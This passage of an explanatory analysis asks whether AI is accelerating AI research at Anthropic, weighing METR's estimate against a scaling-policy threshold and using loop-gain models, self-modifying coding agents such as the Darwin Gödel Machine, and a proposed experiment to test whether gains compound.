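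The evidence does not quite establish that Anthropic has met the policy's threshold, a doubling of its rate of progress. METR's best estimate of the acceleration, 1.9, is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well to either side. The policy also uses the *fastest* sustained earlier rate as its baseline, while METR's baseline is a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company once sustained a faster rate for long enough to count, the acceleration under the policy is smaller than 1.9. But the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. AI's role is easier to settle because the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, though it is unclear whether AI must account for all of it.

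How Anthropic treats the uncertainty matters more than whether it is slightly above or below two. A company that waits for proof that it has crossed an early warning threshold will declare the crossing late, because the proof consists of models it has already built. It would be safer to treat the threshold as crossed once the best estimate is close to two and the company cannot rule out a higher figure. Anthropic was in that position in October according to METR's numbers, and arguably in August according to its own.

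McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". He promised that it would cover the speed of progress, where the company stands relative to its policy, and new steps on safety and security. For readers to check where it stands, Anthropic would have to state three things, none of which would help a rival train a better model: which earlier period it counts as its fastest sustained rate, what its current estimate and range are, and how probable a doubling must be before it declares the threshold crossed.

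## Whether the gains feed the next round

Even if AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, the speed-up could be a one-off. A company that gives its staff good agents may work faster from then on without getting faster again. For the gains to compound, a new model must be a better research tool than the one that helped build it, and its extra help must cause a further improvement in the next model.

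An AI contribution can be real without feeding the next round. For example, AlphaEvolve found a kernel that cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving feeds the next round only if it makes a later Gemini better at finding kernels. Later versions probably are better at this, but more chips and human researchers' ideas would explain nearly all of the improvement.

### What two rounds must show

Suppose model A helps people to build model B, which then helps them to build model C. To establish that the gains feed on one another, an investigator would need to observe four things:

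1. B is better, or arrived sooner, because of A's help.
2. B is a better research tool than A. With the same problem, staff and chips, a team using B finds more improvements that hold up.
3. B's advantage as a research tool comes at least partly from A's help.
4. C is better than it would have been if staff had gone on using A, and C is a better research tool than B.

Most published evidence measures how good the tools are. In Anthropic's test of making a training program run faster, successive Claude models went from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up. Anthropic also compared its models' next steps with researchers' at moments when the researcher had gone off course. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The choice of moments favors the models, but the rise is still informative. Neither test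 shows how much earlier models contributed to the improvement.

### Loop gain

The loop gain is the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes after a full round of development. A better model speeds up research, but the discoveries left after its work are harder to make. The loop gain is the net result of both effects.

Suppose a new training method makes a model one unit better and the loop gain is 0.5. The better model adds half a unit to its successor, which adds a quarter of a unit to the next model. The total improvement, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, approaches 2 units. For any loop gain g below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g).

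| Loop gain | Total after 1 further round | After 3 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 11 | None |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 | None |

If the loop gain is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit in this model. Real progress would still run into limits, because the loop gain would not stay constant forever.

The table also shows why the difference is hard to spot early. After three rounds, loop gains of 0.9 and 1.1 have produced totals of 3.4 and 4.6, and errors in measuring capability could hide much of that gap. With a gain of 0.9 the total eventually levels off at 10, while with a gain of 1.1 it keeps growing.

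Models keep improving even when the loop gain is below 1, because people and new chips contribute in every round. If they add one unit a round and the loop gain is 0.5, the pace settles at two units a round, twice the pace without AI.

The speed of growth also depends on how long a round lasts. At a loop gain of 1.1, the improvement added per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes more than three years if a round lasts six months, and about seven months if a round lasts one month. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that the length of a round limits how fast improvements can build on each other. Extra researchers and chips can produce discoveries faster, but a discovery has to go through training and testing before it improves research tools. With a loop gain of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the effect of an initial improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold a year (1.5²),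 however many agents the company runs.

### When ideas get harder to find

Forethought illustrates the effect of growing difficulty with an imaginary laboratory. AI does all the research there, using a fixed stock of chips. At first, the chips can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies.

Suppose the number of AIs first doubles after 2 months and 2 papers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but the number of AIs doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last.

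The real-world equivalent is the return to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In a fully automated laboratory, progress accelerates if the return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought reports Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. The image-recognition estimate slightly favours acceleration after full automation, but its range also includes returns below 1. It measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in their ability and in the chips they had.

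### The loop as a graph

Today's laboratories still rely on people, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much AI adds to their work. Cunningham and colleagues draw the process as a graph whose nodes are quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, AI capability and human labour. An arrow from one node to another means the first is an input to the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed.

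In the main feedback loop, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The product is 0.4, so a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4% through better AI.

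A shorter loop runs from efficiency straight to discovery, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. In most industries that economists have studied, its elasticity is well below 1. Suppose it is 0.3. For efficiency to grow at a rising percentage rate with people and chips fixed, the two loops must add up to more than 1:

0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7

The short loop's strength is 0.7 below 1, and the main loop's strength is 0.4, so the loop gain is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Because the gain is below 1, this laboratory would slow down without more people or chips. If the main loop's strength were 0.8, the loop gain would be 1.14 and progress would accelerate on its own.

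Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step can break the feedback loop. A shortage of chips for experiments, good data or human judgement would weaken the effect of better AI on discovery. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithms help mainly at large scale, which adds another risk. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Models would then stop improving soon after the company stopped adding chips, even if agents kept finding better algorithms.

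The main loop depends only on the narrow capabilities that help with algorithms. AI could therefore become much better at improving training code, at an accelerating rate, while improving slowly at most other work. An observer who tracked only AI's effect on the economy would miss this acceleration. Optimisation benchmarks would reveal it, but anyone relying on them alone would overstate how much it matters to people outside AI development.

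AI may also speed up only some parts of training. If agents can improve only the parts that use half the compute, Amdahl's law limits the efficiency gain to a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. It could last two or three rounds and look like compounding before it stalled.

They also add loops in which revenue buys chips and data. They expect these loops to be slower, but the loops could sustain an acceleration that the research loop could not sustain alone.

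### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

To estimate the loop gain, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

loop gain = return to research × effort added per unit of capability × capability added per unit of efficiency

They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. The loop gain therefore reaches 1 if each extra index point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop gain to reach 1, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

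The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers little or no measurable productivity gain. If it now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point has raised their productivity by about 9% (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087). The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be strengthening.

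The next table repeats this calculation with other plausible inputs. The uplift of 2.5 is Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, and 1.55 is Greenblatt's. A return of 2.1 follows if inputs still triple and algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Return to research | Loop gain if uplift is 4 | If 2.5 | If 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
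| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. All these figures are probably too high in one respect, because they treat a gain in engineers' productivity as an equal gain in research effort, although experiments also need chips.

In another respect they may be too low. The 9% is an average since February 2025, but the effect of the next index point is what matters now. If the effect grew steadily from zero, it would now be about 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. It is therefore much safer to conclude that the loop was too weak on average than that it is too weak today.

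Research spending provides a separate check on the loop gain. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, the effort added per index point equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that reflects how far better models can replace more copies. Estimates from a 2023 study imply a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would need to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough. This also suggests a loop gain below 1, but the estimates come from old models.

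No company publishes what share of its compute it uses to run AI researchers. OpenAI has disclosed only that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Growth that fast can also lower the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency may not rise as quickly as research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to share three things above all: how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Growth in efficiency and inputs would show which row of the table applies, and a company could publish both as yearly totals without revealing its methods. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from each increase in capability. A company could run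 one by staggering the introduction of a new model across teams.

### What METR's later findings add

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate in September 2026, seven weeks before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled. Cunningham works at METR, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

Progress can nearly double in speed without the loop becoming self-sustaining. If people and chips add one unit a round, a loop gain of 0.1 gives a steady pace of 1.11 units a round, and a loop gain of 0.5 gives a steady pace of 2. A rise from 0.1 to about 0.5 would therefore make progress 1.8 times as fast, and the pace would then level off. METR's result fits the estimate of 0.56 quite well.

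Other findings suggest that the loop is getting stronger. According to The Indian Express, METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Bottlenecks may appear only once agents produce much more than they do now, so not seeing them yet is weak evidence about later rounds. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that METR thinks the pace could, by default, accelerate further.

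The most relevant figures come from staff polls, in which the reported productivity gain doubled to about 12-fold between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If this is taken literally as a doubling of research effort, it would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 index points higher (ln 2 / 0.154). If effort grows with the 0.55 power of labour, as in Greenblatt's formula, the limit falls to about 2.5 points. Anthropic could publish the two scores, but the weakness of the polls would still be the larger source of uncertainty.

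### Two other criteria

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* proposes a reproduction number for AI improvements, similar to the number of new infections that each case of a disease causes. It is the recursive gain, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Suppose one unit of improvement could make research 10% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost because contributions fail review or don't work at full scale. If the same unit also makes further discoveries 4% harder, the number is 0.10 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 1.25, which is above 1, so improvements compound. If only 30% of the benefit survives, the number is 0.75 and improvements die away.

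This condition is mathematically close to the one in Cunningham and colleagues' model, but it shows the loss before adoption separately. The surviving fraction can be high in a laboratory where people approve every change, if they do so efficiently. It can fall when agents produce more than people can check.

The reproduction number doesn't depend directly on how fast research is going. A company that doubles its staff and chips may progress faster without strengthening the loop, while a loop that has just become self-amplifying may at first look like ordinary progress. The slope of a benchmark chart therefore can't show whether the loop is self-amplifying. Weak loops can still have large effects. In one of the paper's illustrative scenarios, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet feedback brings a distant capability milestone forward from 96 years away to 74.

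A group of companies can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company has one. Suppose two companies copy each other's methods, and each unit of improvement at one causes 0.7 units of further improvement at that company and 0.4 at the other. The loop gain is below 1 within each company (0.7) but above 1 across the two (1.1), so a study of only one company could miss the loop.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) defines improvement as recursive if a system helps produce its successor, and the successor then achieves a comparable further improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources. This has to continue along a chain of systems under the same evaluator and the same rules for counting work.

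Sunehag's criterion measures further improvement from the successor's own level. If model A made training 5% more efficient, the relevant measure is how much work its successor, B, needs to gain the next 5%, now that the easiest ideas have been used. Giving A and B the same old problem would show only that B is a better tool. The criterion is demanding, and a laboratory with a loop gain of 0.5 would fail it because its better AI would not make up for the harder research.

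Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately, which can change the conclusion about whether gains compound. Suppose one 5% improvement takes 100 researcher-hours and 1,000 chip-hours, and the next takes 40 researcher-hours and 3,000 chip-hours. People and machines can work in parallel, and the laboratory has 10 researcher-hours available a day. If it also has 1,000 chip-hours a day, researcher time is the bottleneck, and the time per improvement falls from 10 days to 4. If it has only 100 chip-hours a day, the time rises from 10 days to 30. A fall in human effort is therefore not enough to show compounding.

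### Programs that rewrite their own code

Researchers can study these questions more easily in small systems than in a whole company. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program called a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025).

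The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent studies its own failures on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

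After 80 steps, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Repeated search alone could produce this rise, since 80 attempts by an agent that never got better at making changes would also find some good ones.

Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the original agent, rather than the improved ones, made all the modifications. Agents could still accumulate useful features. The full system did significantly better, which is good evidence that its gains came from more than a longer search. It also beat a control that kept no archive and always built on the latest version.

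The evidence for compounding has two weaknesses. The same number of steps can take different amounts of computation, because a modified agent may work longer on each one. The system is also designed on the assumption that a better coder is better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement is a coding task here. But in the Polyglot experiment, one model modified the code and another was tested on the benchmark, so the score could not directly measure the ability of the agent modifying the code.

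The loop is also much smaller than the one at an AI company. The system improved the tools around its underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work, but did not change the model itself. Zhang and colleagues left training new models to future work because it was too expensive.

Later systems address some of these problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well an agent and its descendants (its clade) perform. A mediocre coder that produces excellent descendants can therefore rank above a good coder whose descendants are no better than it is. *Hyperagents* (2026) introduces a system that can also rewrite the procedure for proposing improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set that procedure and the system could not change it. In the main control in *Hyperagents*, the agent that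 modifies the others stays the same for the whole run. If the full system beats this control with equal computation, the improvement process must have improved.

Compounding could be weak even if an improved agent beats the original at every step, because both may find less each time. To establish a loop gain of 1 or more, researchers would have to show that the improved agents' gains don't shrink as the problems get harder.

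### A direct test

An AI company could extend the fixed-agent control to successive models. It would give each generation the same research task, staff time and computation, let it build on the previous result, and compare the results with those from a line of research that uses the first model throughout. The following design and its numbers are hypothetical.

The task is to improve a training recipe, meaning the methods, settings and data used to train a model. In round one, a team with model 1 makes the recipe 10% more efficient. The company uses the improved recipe to train model 2 with as much compute as it used for model 1. In round two, one team uses model 2 and another uses model 1, and both start from the improved recipe. The table shows three possible results.

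| | Gains compound | Better tool, but gains fade | No better tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, original recipe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Model 1, improved recipe | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Model 2, improved recipe | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| Loop gain | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The fall from 10% to 6% shows how much harder the research has become, because the model is the same for both figures. In the first column of results, the rise from 6% to 12% shows how much better model 2 is as a tool, because the recipe is the same for both figures. The loop gain is the ratio of the second effect to the first on a logarithmic scale, ln(12/6) / ln(10/6), or about 1.4. When model 2 gains only 9%, it is clearly a better tool than model 1, but not by enough to offset the harder research.

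The company then uses model 2's recipe to produce model 3 and repeats the comparison. The line that keeps model 1 continues from its own latest recipe, which shows how much a longer search would have found. Model 1 should also work on the newest recipe from the other line, so that the analysts can again separate the effects of better tools from those of harder problems. A third round would help distinguish a lasting feedback loop from a temporary speedup.

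As in the trial across teams, the compute budget must cover the chips that run the agents, and each line needs several teams assigned at random. The company should record human and machine work separately. Teams in different lines must not share discoveries during the test. The task should be private, since a newer model's training data may include published solutions to an older task.

The main obstacle is that a model small enough to train repeatedly may be too weak to do useful research. The company could start from a capable model and repeat only the last part of its training, such as reinforcement learning on research tasks. That would be far cheaper, but it would measure the loop only for that part of training.

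An even cheaper version would use models the company already has. Teams would improve the same small training recipe with last year's model, then this year's, then the newest internal one, while a control line kept using last year's model. This would show whether each generation is a better research tool than the last, and whether the models are improving fast enough to keep up as the problems get harder. It could not show that AI help had made the newer models better, because they also benefit from more chips and from human ideas. If the newest model could not keep up even with those advantages, the research loop alone would be very unlikely to sustain an acceleration on that kind of task.
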